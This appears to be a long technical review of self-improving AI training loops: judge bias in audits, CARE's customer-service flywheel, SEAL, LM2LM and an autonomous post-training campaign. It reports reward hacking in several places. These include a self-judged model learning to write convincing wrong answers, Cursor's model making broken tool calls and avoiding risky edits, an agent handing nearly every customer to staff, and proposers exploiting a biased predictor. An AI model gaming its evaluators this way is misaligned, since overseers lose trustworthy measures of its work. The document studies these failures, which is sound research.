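Let u be a system's true score. The judge inside the loop has a bias, b, such as extra credit for long answers, plus some random noise, ε. The grader in the audit shares a fraction λ of that bias and has its own noise, ξ. For any system c:

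- Development score: r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + ε(c)
- Audit score: a(c) = u(c) + λ · b(c) + ξ(c)

If λ is 0, the audit's errors have nothing to do with the judge's bias. If λ is 1, the audit is effectively the same judge again. Now take the audit score of the final system, S, and subtract that of the starting system, s₀:

a(S) − a(s₀) = [u(S) − u(s₀)] + λ · [b(S) − b(s₀)] + [ξ(S) − ξ(s₀)]

If the audit's own noise averages out to zero for every system that the loop might select, the last bracket disappears on average. This leaves:

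expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × expected rise in bias

Suppose a model has a true score of 40 and receives 5 extra points from the judge for long answers. After six accepted changes its true score is 42, but its answers are so much longer that the extra credit has risen to 17. The judge's score has gone from 45 to 59, a gain of 14 points, of which only 2 are real. The audit's verdict depends on λ:

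| Share of the judge's bias (λ) | Audit score before | Audit score after | Audited gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 42.5 | 50.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 45 | 59 | 14 |

Using new or additional questions does not help, because the formula does not depend on the number of questions. A larger audit with λ = 0.5 would only measure the wrong gain of 8 points more precisely. The error also builds up over a run. If each accepted change raises the bias by at least δ and no change lowers it, the audit overstates the true gain by at least λδ per accepted change. In the example, δ could be 2, and six changes at λ = 0.5 add 6 false points. If a loop makes answers shorter and the audit is still biased towards long ones, the audit will instead understate the improvement.

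The derivation assumes that all scores share one scale and that the grader's bias is a simple multiple of the judge's, so it won't predict the exact error in a real experiment. It also doesn't account for changes of judge. When M2 replaces M1 as judge, the development scores could rise just because M2 gives the same answers higher scores.

The self-play study mentioned earlier, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), is an extreme real case. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K but hid the correct answers from the loop and rewarded the model according to its own judgment of its answers. The model learned to write wrong answers that looked right, so the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at 20% across three runs with different random seeds.

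Judges from other companies did not solve the problem. Models from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted many of the false answers, and a panel that required three families to agree still accepted 55% of them. If this panel also accepted every correct answer, it would pass roughly 61% of the answers from a model that gets 20% right, since at least 74% of all answers were wrong but passed the original judge. Stronger judges, instructions to recompute the answer, and training directly against the panel also failed to fix the problem.

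Zhou blames the judge's tendency, once it sees a proposed answer, to assess whether the answer is plausible instead of whether it is correct. He reports that a "de-anchored" reward, which avoids tying the verdict to the proposed answer, kept false acceptances at zero throughout training.

The experiment suppressed the models' reasoning, which helps explain the low accuracy on school-level problems. Because the pass rate can't exceed 100%, a model with 20% accuracy can have a gap between pass rate and accuracy of at most 80 points, and the loop reached 74. At 95% accuracy, the gap could be at most 5 points. The danger is therefore smaller where a model is already reliable, but people most want it to improve on the tasks it mostly gets wrong.

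Similar but less extreme patterns appear in systems that their developers describe as recursive. In MASS, one model acts as the agent, the evaluator and the optimiser, and one of the two outside judges is a model that also wrote its practice tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that MASS's scores from judges rose while its results stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code. The Red Queen Gödel Machine trains proof writers together with the graders that score their proofs. It beat a system designed by people when its own grader was on the panel, but without that grader the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

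The only way to estimate λ is to compare the audit with a reference that does not share the bias, such as a program that checks the answer, a fixed set of human labels or a panel of experts whose agreement is known. Zhou's results show that using a judge from another company is not enough, and the same model can even share less of the bias if it gets a different prompt. A reference is usually available for mathematics and code, but often not for the open-ended requests that Self-Rewarding was meant to handle. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive. In 14 of them, the system could change its own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests, and 8 of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

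## CARE: retraining a customer-service agent on its own logs

A company with a deployed product can see what happens when people use it, which is evidence that a self-rewarding model lacks. A data flywheel trains the model on records of that use, but most companies with deployed agents don't do this. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 70% of the agents they studied rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model instead of changing its weights.

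### How a data flywheel works

Airbnb's customer-support system, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, is a typical flywheel:

1. **Use.** A customer sends a message, and a language model drafts two replies for a member of the support staff.
2. **Logging.** The system records the conversation, the drafts and the help documents behind them.
3. **Finding failures.** The staff member picks the better draft, explains whether they would use it, and marks documents that are irrelevant or missing.
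4. **Labelling.** People and a language model check these annotations against what the staff member actually did. The reliable ones become training examples.
5. **Retraining.** Training updates the models that find documents and write replies.
6. **Release.** Developers test the new models on a curated set of cases and deploy them, and the next conversations start the cycle again.

In a pilot with 40 support staff and more than 5,000 cases, an update took weeks instead of three months. The helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713. Retraining on annotations that Airbnb had collected the old way, outside live conversations, reached 0.691, so about 60% of the gain didn't depend on the new system.

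Finding out what to fix is often the hardest step, because a bad rating shows that a user was unhappy but rarely which part of the system to retrain. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an internal assistant at the chip company NVIDIA that received 495 thumbs-down ratings. Only 26 came from sending a question to the wrong specialist module, and about 16 from rephrasing a question badly. The remaining 91.5% had other causes.

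An agent can take over much of the engineers' work here. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort labelled failures into types, build training data and retrain a much smaller model rather than itself. Claude rejected any update that broke more than two answers the smaller model used to get right. On synthetic logs, the smaller model improved or held steady in all seven scenarios, whereas naive retraining lowered its score by up to 43 points.

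### CARE: finding a failure and its cause

CARE is a similar system that serves real customers. Jiang, Lei and colleagues call it "grounded recursive self-improvement" in *CARE* (2026). The system belongs to Keeta, the food-delivery brand that the Chinese company Meituan is using to expand abroad, according to Caixin Global (2026). In seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong, the agent looks up orders, issues refunds and hands difficult conversations to staff. It originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Keeta wanted to replace with a cheaper model of its own.

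The first version, V0, started from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model with 31 billion weights, and learned to imitate roughly 15,000 filtered conversations from the existing system. It then took over part of the live traffic. Five rounds of retraining on its own failures produced V1 to V5.

In each round, an external frontier model continuously inspects the conversations. It closely examines the most suspicious ones, along with some that are borderline or look harmless, so that it can also find new kinds of failure. The prompts omit existing quality labels and the model version because either could bias the verdict. An independent reviewer must then confirm each failure.

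One conversation from 1 August 2026 shows why a confirmed failure isn't automatically a training example. A customer had paid for desserts from one merchant but received no confirmation. The agent looked up an older order from a different merchant and reported that it had arrived. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but then displayed the same order again. The customer clicked to confirm that order, and the conversation ended with a transfer to staff before anyone had checked the right one.

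The inspection confirmed the failure in 18.5 minutes. But the tool that identifies orders had also returned the wrong one, so the model may not be the only culprit. If engineers should really fix the tool, training on this case could teach the model to work around it instead. CARE therefore assigns every confirmed failure to a cause before using it:

| Cause | What happens |
|---|---|
| The model's decision | It becomes training data |
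| The business policy or prompt | Its owner revises it |
| A tool, the harness or the routing | Engineers repair it |
| A mistaken inspection | The label is void, and the evaluator needs recalibration |
| Infrastructure, such as a timeout | Operators restore the service |

When possible, the external model replays the case, changing either the learner, the policy or the tools and keeping the other two fixed. If it still can't isolate the cause, it records several causes or none.

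Jiang and colleagues don't report how often these attributions are right. Results elsewhere suggest the task is difficult. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods for finding the decisive error in a failed agent run. The best picked the exact step 52.7% of the time on one benchmark and 80.3% on another. CARE can set unclear cases aside, so it may do better on the ones it keeps.

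### Turning a failure into training

CARE cuts a failed conversation at the model's first wrong decision and removes the rest from the model's input. GPT-5.6 Sol then writes the smallest correction that the model could have justified at that moment. For example, if a tool returned only "not picked up" and the model told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food, the correction can remove that claim but can't add an order status that emerged later. A separate verifier checks the correction against the policy in force at the time.

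The model doesn't learn to copy this correction. Instead, it writes a new reply of its own, and a frozen copy of the same model acts as its teacher. The teacher also reads the diagnosis and the correction. At each token (a word or part of one), training compares the probabilities that the two assign to what comes next:

- loss = max(0, Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v)))

Here q is the teacher's probability for token v, p is the student's, and the sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. Suppose the reply could begin by reporting a delivery or by asking which order the customer means. The student gives these openings probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the teacher, which is given a diagnosis of what went wrong, gives them 10% and 90%. The loss is about 1.15, and training makes the student more likely to ask. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the two models' probabilities nearly match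 and the loss is close to zero, so the rest of the student's behaviour mostly stays the same.

The last round had only 280 corrections. Fine-tuning directly on them made the model emit tool calls without stopping. Direct preference optimisation, the method that Self-Rewarding uses, made it hand nearly every customer to staff in the first turn.

### Release gates and results

Each candidate first takes a simulation test with 559 cases. A language model plays the customer, and a separate program keeps track of orders and refunds. A refund counts only if the agent actually issued it. The candidate passes a case if it takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and reaches the right outcome. The inspection procedure then looks for bad cases in the same conversations, including rude or confusing replies. The combined score is:

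- S = ½ · [simulation accuracy + (100 − bad-case rate)]

A candidate must at least match the deployed version on S. It then serves real customers alongside GPT-5.4, and a person decides whether to approve it. Because S is an average, a gain on one measure can offset a loss on the other. *RL-ADA* (2026), a framework for training business dialogue agents in simulation, instead proposes a separate, higher threshold for critical tasks such as fraud detection.

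| Version | Simulation accuracy | Bad cases | S | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

Satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars. Each version was compared separately with GPT-5.4 over the same days, which matters because engineers also changed the harness between versions.

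V5 had the lowest bad-case rate of all the models in the main comparison, including Gemini-3.5-Flash at 6.44% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 4.97%, but those models had not been trained for this job. The untrained Gemma model passed only 79.0% of the simulated cases, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from imitating the old system's conversations, before the loop began.

The final drop in bad cases looks real but is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues trained four candidates with different loss settings, compared them on the same 559 cases, and chose the best as V5. All four had fewer bad cases than V4, with an average rate of 2.3%, so a lucky choice among them can't explain the drop. But two of the four scored below V4 on S and would have failed the gate. The inspection procedure also supplies the failures for training, so a bias in it could affect both the training data and the test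 results.

A model can also get a low bad-case rate by avoiding difficult work. The model that handed nearly every conversation to staff had a rate of 1.88% but passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. V5 clearly doesn't do this to the same extent, but its accuracy fell by about a point. Jiang and colleagues monitor how often each version hands customers to staff but don't report the figures, which would help show whether V5 is avoiding difficult work.

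Customer satisfaction is the more independent measure. V0 trailed GPT-5.4 by 4.57 points (p = 0.03), while V5's lead of 1.73 points could easily be chance (p = 0.47). These p-values imply a standard error of about 3.2 points for the 6.3-point improvement from V0 to V5, which puts it at the edge of statistical significance. Parity with GPT-5.4 is still valuable to Keeta because the median reply takes 27.7% less time, and replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%, not counting research and extra staff.

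### Is CARE recursive?

CARE meets two of the requirements for recursion because it collects detailed evidence about its own model's failures and its updates persist in the weights. But the retrained model doesn't analyze that evidence or choose the change. The external model finds the failures, attributes them and writes the corrections, so V5 isn't used for error attribution in the next round. People repair the tools, revise the policies, choose the training settings and approve each release.

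The retrained model does contribute its own mistakes and acts as its own teacher. As in self-training, a better version might turn the same diagnosis into better lessons. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by giving V0 and V4 the same diagnoses and using each to teach a copy of the same student.

The attribution procedure has no rule for learning from past rounds. The closest thing is the screening step before it, which uses confirmed failures and false alarms as examples for judging later conversations. One round can therefore change which failures the next one finds. By Luo and colleagues' criterion, this is a small recursive element, because part of the improver changes with its own history. But that part belongs to the external inspector, and there is no evidence yet that later versions of the screener lead to better successor agents.

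Jiang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They use "self" to mean that the model supplies the experience and the teacher, and they describe CARE as "self-improving in its weights and training experience, not autonomous". They keep the diagnosis outside the model because a model that judges its own failures could reinforce them. This is a sensible precaution given Zhou's results. Their usage is also common in industry. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* applies the term to a loop that revises prompts and tools while the model's weights stay frozen.

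The best argument against calling CARE recursive self-improvement comes from the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, which Jiang and colleagues cite in support of the label. They place CARE in the survey's "bounded" class, where people supervise an otherwise automatic loop, but the survey distinguishes that class from recursive self-improvement. In practice, the learner's progress also doesn't make the improver any better. If Keeta replaced V5 with another company's model, the inspection, attribution and corrections would continue as before. CARE is therefore more accurately described as a highly automated data flywheel. It would be closer to recursion if the model proposed its own corrections or the inspector evolved alongside it, both of which Jiang and colleagues list as future work.

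### What real users add

A closed laboratory loop can run for months on wrong assumptions about its users. From V0 to V1, CARE's simulation scores improved on both measures, while the satisfaction gap nearly doubled. With so few ratings, chance may explain some of the increase in the gap, but only live use could have revealed a problem. V1 still became the starting point for V2, so the online check evidently didn't require a candidate to match GPT-5.4.

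Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, retrains on live use much faster and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is easier to simulate than the programmer, so Cursor turns real users' reactions into rewards. In a live comparison, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

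A model trained on evidence from users can still game its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so its model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. CARE avoids training on satisfaction directly, partly because few customers leave ratings and a late courier can lower the rating even when the agent handled the conversation well.

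The bigger limit is that a flywheel learns only from the tasks users bring. Conversations with Keeta's customers won't show whether the model is getting worse at mathematics, and even serious problems with deliveries may be too rare to appear. A problem that comes up once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a round of 10,000. Customers may also stop asking for help with things the agent handles badly, which removes the evidence it would need to improve.

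## SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In CARE, an outside model writes the corrections that the agent learns from. In SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the model does this itself and is trained to do it better. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the textbook. They call the model's notes a self-edit. In one experiment a self-edit is a set of training examples, and in the other it is the settings for a training run. A self-edit is good if a model performs better after training with it.

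### Two nested loops

SEAL needs some material, C, such as an encyclopedia passage, and a test on it, τ, such as questions with known answers. The inner loop finds out how useful one self-edit is:

1. The model, with weights θ, reads C and writes a self-edit, SE.
2. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on SE gives the copy new weights, θ′.
3. The copy takes the test, τ.
4. The self-edit earns a reward of 1 if training on it improved the test result, and 0 otherwise.

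The outer loop uses these rewards to make the model better at writing self-edits:

1. The current model, θₜ, writes several self-edits for each item in a batch of material.
2. The inner loop tests each self-edit on a separate copy.
3. A script keeps the self-edits that earned a reward.
4. Fine-tuning θₜ to write those self-edits when it reads the same material produces θₜ₊₁.
5. SEAL discards the copies, and the next round starts from θₜ₊₁.

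The outer loop is ReST-EM, with self-edits instead of solutions to problems. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, but training was unstable.

The outer loop discards the copies that learned the passages and keeps a model that has only become better at writing self-edits. After this training, the model can read new material, write a self-edit and keep the weights that result from training on it.

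Rewards also go out of date. A self-edit that teaches a fact is useful only to a model that doesn't already know it, so its reward depends on θ. SEAL therefore has to rerun the inner loop in every round instead of reusing old scores.

### Learning facts from a passage

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Such questions are normally easy for the model because the passage is provided, but here it had to answer from memory after training. The model was prompted to list implications of the passage. For example, if a passage said that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the model could write that construction began around 1924.

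In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Zweiger and colleagues tested each self-edit in three training runs and kept the best one per passage. They then measured accuracy on 974 questions about 200 other passages, training on one passage at a time:

| What the model trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
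| The same, after one round | 43.7% |
| The same, after two rounds | 47.0% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so how the text presents the facts matters a lot. Two rounds of reinforcement learning added 7.3 points, well beyond what chance would explain with this many questions. The 0.7-point lead over training on implications written by GPT-4.1 is much less certain, since each score has a standard error of at least 1.6 points. Still, matching data from a far larger model is a good result for a model of this size.

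It is less clear whether SEAL's data or GPT-4.1's was better when the model trained on all 200 passages together. The June 2025 version of the paper gives 43.8% for SEAL's data and 39.4% for GPT-4.1's. But SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a secondary summary published after the paper's revision, gives 58.2% and 59.4%, which would put GPT-4.1 slightly ahead.

Zweiger and colleagues also noticed that reinforcement learning seemed to make self-edits longer, so they checked whether a different prompt could produce the same gains:

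| Instruction in the prompt | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

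Adding the word "long" to the prompt improved the untrained model by 9.6 points, more than two rounds of reinforcement learning did with the original prompt. Reinforcement learning still helped with every prompt, so it taught the model something beyond writing more. Zweiger and colleagues report that reinforcement learning added roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but with the "long" prompt it added only 2.5 points over two rounds, and accuracy fell slightly in the second round.

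Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it involves training and testing a model, whereas STaR only checks an answer against a key. One round of SEAL needs 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 training runs, which take about six hours on two H100 processors and produce just 50 examples for the outer loop to learn from.

### Choosing how to train on a puzzle

The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here the self-edit was a set of choices from a menu rather than text to study. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, could add rotated, flipped or resized versions of the example grids. It could also set how far each training step moves the weights, how often to repeat the examples, and whether to learn from all of the text or only the answers.

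Zweiger and colleagues picked 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing, all of which the model could solve with the best known settings. In a single outer round, the model wrote 15 self-edits for each training puzzle. It then wrote five for each test puzzle, 40 in total:

| Method | Self-edits or attempts that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 0% |
| Self-edits before reinforcement learning | 20% |
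| Self-edits after reinforcement learning | 72.5% |
| Settings that people worked out in earlier research | 100% |

A rise from 8 to 29 successes out of 40 is large, even with only eight puzzles. But the researchers chose puzzles that the human settings could solve, and those settings are the same for every puzzle. The model could therefore have done well by learning one good combination and using it everywhere, and the success rates don't show whether it did that or worked out what each puzzle needed.

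### Forgetting earlier material

A model that keeps its self-edits has to learn new material without forgetting the old. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by giving the model eight passages in sequence. The model trained on a self-edit for each passage, and after every update they retested it on all the passages so far. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse.

This is catastrophic forgetting, a long-standing problem with neural networks. The same weights store many facts, and training on a new passage changes those weights without protecting the facts already stored. Small losses can add up over many edits. If each update erased 3% of what remained of the first passage, the model would retain 78% of it after eight more updates and 5% after a hundred.

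SEAL's reward does nothing to prevent this, because the test covers only the new material. A self-edit that teaches a passage well but damages everything else still gets a reward of 1. Zweiger and colleagues suggest subtracting from the reward when accuracy on earlier tasks falls. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) instead keeps old knowledge in the training data by having a frozen copy of the earlier model generate text for the new one to train on. SEAL's inner loop uses ordinary fine-tuning, and Jyo Pari, one of SEAL's developers, told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting.

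Forgetting could do more harm in SEAL than in a model that only answers questions. SEAL uses the same weights to store the passages and to generate the self-edits, so a long series of updates might damage its ability to learn from the next passage. The experiment tracked only accuracy on the passages.

### Closer to recursion than self-training

STaR makes a model better at solving problems by training it on solutions that reach the right answer. SEAL instead keeps a self-edit if training on it improves the model's performance, so the model gets better at producing useful training data. Producing that data is part of the improver's job, and in SEAL the learner and the improver are the same weights. As the model gets better at writing self-edits, the next round also has better candidates to choose from.

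However, the model writes its self-edits from the passage alone, without any record of its own mistakes. Evaluation results affect it only through the outer loop's choice of self-edits. It can learn to write short, separate statements because they are generally easy to memorise, and Zweiger and colleagues think it settled on roughly that style. But if it keeps confusing two particular dates, it can't detect this and write extra examples about them.

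People also made most of the important decisions, including which tasks, prompts and reward test to use. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. That study let the model write its own self-edit templates, but it kept one fixed method of updating the weights and covered only one round of improvement. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) drops the training step. Its models work out changes to their weights, write them as code, and test each edited version against the original on the same problems.

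SEAL also needs questions with reference answers for every passage in the outer loop. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require self-improvement to continue without ongoing human annotation. SEAL could do this only until its supply of questions ran out. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. That would remove the limit, but the model might then learn to write easy questions, or questions that reflect its misunderstanding of the text.

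SEAL's self-edits teach the model about passages, not about how to write self-edits. It learns to write them through a procedure designed by people. The model can't improve that procedure by becoming a better writer, so progress can stop once its writing style has settled. Zweiger and colleagues report diminishing returns after the second round. Pari said that larger models write more useful self-edits, but that the team hadn't tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains.

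Even the improvement in writing is hard to isolate, because the trained model both writes the self-edits and learns from them. Some of the 7.3-point gain could come from the model getting better at learning from self-edits. A swap test could separate the two effects by having the original and trained models write self-edits for copies of the same learner. SEAL's design allows for separate teacher and student models, but Zweiger and colleagues used one model for both.

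### LM2LM: learning to propose better experiments

SEAL's rewards are slow to compute, but testing an idea for building a language model takes far longer because it requires training a model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such test takes about 45 hours on a B200 processor for a model with 486 million weights. At that rate, reinforcement learning with 25,600 proposals would cost over $16 million. The paper's system, LM2LM, replaces most of the training runs with predictions.

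The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a description of a small language model's training recipe and the results of earlier experiments on it. It then suggests a change, such as a different schedule for the size of the training steps. A builder, GPT-6 Astra, turns the suggestion into code. The gain from a proposal is

- g = b − ℓ

where b is the small model's prediction error with the original recipe and ℓ is its error with the change. A third model, GPT-6 Sol, predicts this gain from records of real experiments in its prompt. Neither the builder nor the predictor changes its weights during training, which works as follows:

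1. Researchers run 100 real experiments and give the results to the predictor.
2. The proposer writes eight proposals for each situation, and the predictor estimates their gains.
3. Reinforcement learning makes proposals with above-average estimates more likely. It penalises invalid or repeated proposals and gives a bonus to unusual ones.
4. At three points during training, the builder runs about 30 of the current proposals with the highest estimates. The predictor adds the real results to its records.

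The whole process used 200 real runs. Lin and colleagues then tested the proposer on 10 tasks that it had not trained on. Some involved autoregressive models, which write one token after another, and others involved diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps. Each proposer made four suggestions in each of 78 situations, and Lin and colleagues measured the gains with real training runs:

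| Proposer | Average gain, autoregressive | Harmful proposals | Average gain, diffusion | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| The same, with 300 records in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| The same, with 300 records in its prompt | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned on successful proposals | −22.95 | 66.5% | −3.72 | 52.8% |
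| LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

The autoregressive gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, and the diffusion gains are in hundredths of a nat per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits). LM2LM's average autoregressive gain is a 1.28% reduction in prediction error.

LM2LM convincingly improves on the untrained proposer. With the same builder and the same number of proposals, it did better in 56 of the 60 autoregressive situations and all 18 diffusion ones. Its lead over GPT-6 Sol is less general. When GPT-6 Sol had 300 records in its prompt, LM2LM beat it in only about 52% of the autoregressive situations. LM2LM's higher average comes mostly from one family of small models, Qwen3, which accounts for 12 of the 60 situations but about 79% of the total gain. Without that family, LM2LM's average is still higher, at 4.42 compared with at most 3.09. On another family, NanoChat, LM2LM's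 proposals made the models slightly worse on average, and GPT-6 Sol with records did better in every situation.

Lin and colleagues also trained a proposer without any Qwen3 records and tested it on Qwen3 models. Its average gain was 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from other families. The proposer therefore learned something that transfers to unfamiliar models, although Qwen3 seems to be the family with the most room for improvement.

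Generating LM2LM's training data cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 for the 300 real experiments. Training the proposer brought the total to $56,100, reducing the saving to about 6%.

Compared with SEAL, LM2LM more directly trains a model, the proposer, to get better at improving other models. It compares the proposer before and after this training, using the same starting points. But the loop isn't closed, because the models it improves in the held-out tests never become the next proposer, and the proposer never suggests changes to its own training. The proposer has 27 billion weights, while those models have 115 million to 486 million. People also assembled the library of possible changes and fixed the size and training data of each model.

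### What happens when the predictor is wrong

The proposer trains only on predicted gains, so if the predictor consistently overrates some kind of proposal, training makes that kind more common. A biased judge has the same effect in self-rewarding.

Suppose the proposer generates two changes equally often. The predictor correctly scores the first at 1, but scores the second at 1.2 when its real effect is −1.5. The average prediction is 1.1 and the average real gain is −0.25. Training then favours the second change because it has the higher score. Once the proposer generates only the second change, the average prediction has risen to 1.2, while the average real gain has fallen to −1.5.

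Lin and colleagues observed this in a version of LM2LM whose predictor never received new results. Early in training, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By step 128 it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. The predictor hadn't changed, but the proposer had moved towards the kinds of proposals that the predictor misjudged. One kind changed how much text NanoChat models process before each weight update. The predictor scored this change between +0.7 and +1.25, but its real score was about −1.46. Its share of the NanoChat proposals grew from about 30% to 79%.

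In the full system, the builder tried this change seven times at the first check, and five of those runs made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change a negative score, and the change's share fell to 8%. With regular checks, the predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%.

Real results can mislead the predictor too. In another version, the builder ran randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones. One change to OLMo, another family of small models, happened to work well on a training task, and the predictor began to reward it. That change came to make up 53% of the proposals on the held-out OLMo tasks, where it made the models worse on average. This version's average autoregressive gain was 10.84, compared with 14.76 for a predictor that had 200 records from the start and no later checks.

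A wrong prediction can also end up in the proposer's evidence. LM2LM adds predicted gains to the experiment histories that the proposer reads, to create more training situations with little compute. A change whose gain was overestimated can therefore earn a high reward and later appear in a history as a success.

Even with regular checks, 30% to 36% of the proposals that training reinforced were actually worse than their group's average. This is tolerable in LM2LM because real training runs decide the final scores, so the predictor's mistakes can't inflate them. If a loop also used predictions to decide which changes to keep, a harmful change could become part of the system that proposes the next one.

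## A-Evolve-Training: an agent that runs repeated post-training

LM2LM replaces most of its training runs with predictions because real runs are too expensive. Amazon's A-Evolve-Training does the real runs, on a much larger model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of agents repeatedly post-trained a 30-billion-weight version of Nemotron, a family of open models from NVIDIA. The agents completed four rounds over several weeks, and no human intervened between the initial setup and the submission of the final model.

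Shi and colleagues believe nobody had publicly reported autonomous post-training at this scale before. Earlier demonstrations used models with about 124 million weights, on which an experiment can take five minutes. With 30 billion weights, feedback on one trial takes hours or days, so the agents can test only a few ideas and can rarely repeat a trial to check whether a good score was luck.

The goal was to do well in the NVIDIA Nemotron-Reasoning Challenge, in which all entrants train the same starting model to solve logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a hidden rule, such as how a string of bits changes, and then apply it. A public leaderboard ranks the entries.

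### One round of the campaign

People first prepared a starting setup with the base model, a pipeline for building training data, and code for training and evaluation. They checked that all of it worked, so that the agents wouldn't waste expensive runs on broken code. Each round then went as follows:

1. Eight identical agents, called workers, each received a fresh copy of the starting setup. One ran it unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the training schedule.
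2. The workers edited their copies, launched the training jobs, fixed whatever went wrong and evaluated several checkpoints on a set of development puzzles.
3. Each worker recorded its changes, scores and failures.
4. A collector agent combined these records with the current public leaderboard in a round report. The report always had the same five sections, one of which compared development scores with leaderboard scores.
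5. A meta agent read the report and rewrote the search policy, which told the next round's workers what to try.

The search policy listed the best settings so far, the kinds of change worth exploring, and the improvement needed to accept a change. It also had a growing list of dead ends under the heading "Don't waste budget on". The meta agent could rewrite all of this, but not its own instructions, which Shi and colleagues call its constitution. The constitution made the leaderboard authoritative and required the meta agent to switch to other kinds of change if leaderboard scores stalled for two rounds.

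Every round started from the original model and code, even after an earlier round had produced a winning recipe. If a new data mix worked in round 2, the policy could include an instruction for the workers to use it in round 3. The workers had no memory of earlier rounds, so only the policy and a log of discoveries carried over.

### Why specialised agents failed

Shi and colleagues originally organised the agents like a human research team, with separate agents for data, training and evaluation. Each agent built on the others' intermediate results. This didn't work, and they think there were two reasons.

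The hardest part of post-training is understanding how different choices interact. For example, a new data mix might need a different training schedule, but a data specialist doesn't control the schedule. Today's coding agents can handle the whole job, and dividing it up makes these interactions harder to see.

The other reason is that errors accumulate when agents build on each other's work. Suppose the data agent introduces a flaw that costs two points, and the training agent then finds a setting that adds two points. The score doesn't change, so the good setting looks useless. If every agent starts from the same setup, the flaw affects only the agent that introduced it.

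Both explanations are plausible, but Shi and colleagues report no measurements from the earlier design. Its failure might also have depended on the particular agents or how they shared their work.

### When higher development scores stopped helping

The final model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard, where the top entry scored 0.87. It ranked 8th of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. The human-prepared starting setup already scored 0.80, so the agents closed 0.06 of the 0.07 gap to the top entry.

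| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better training settings raised both scores |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Gains added up, but small ones could be noise |
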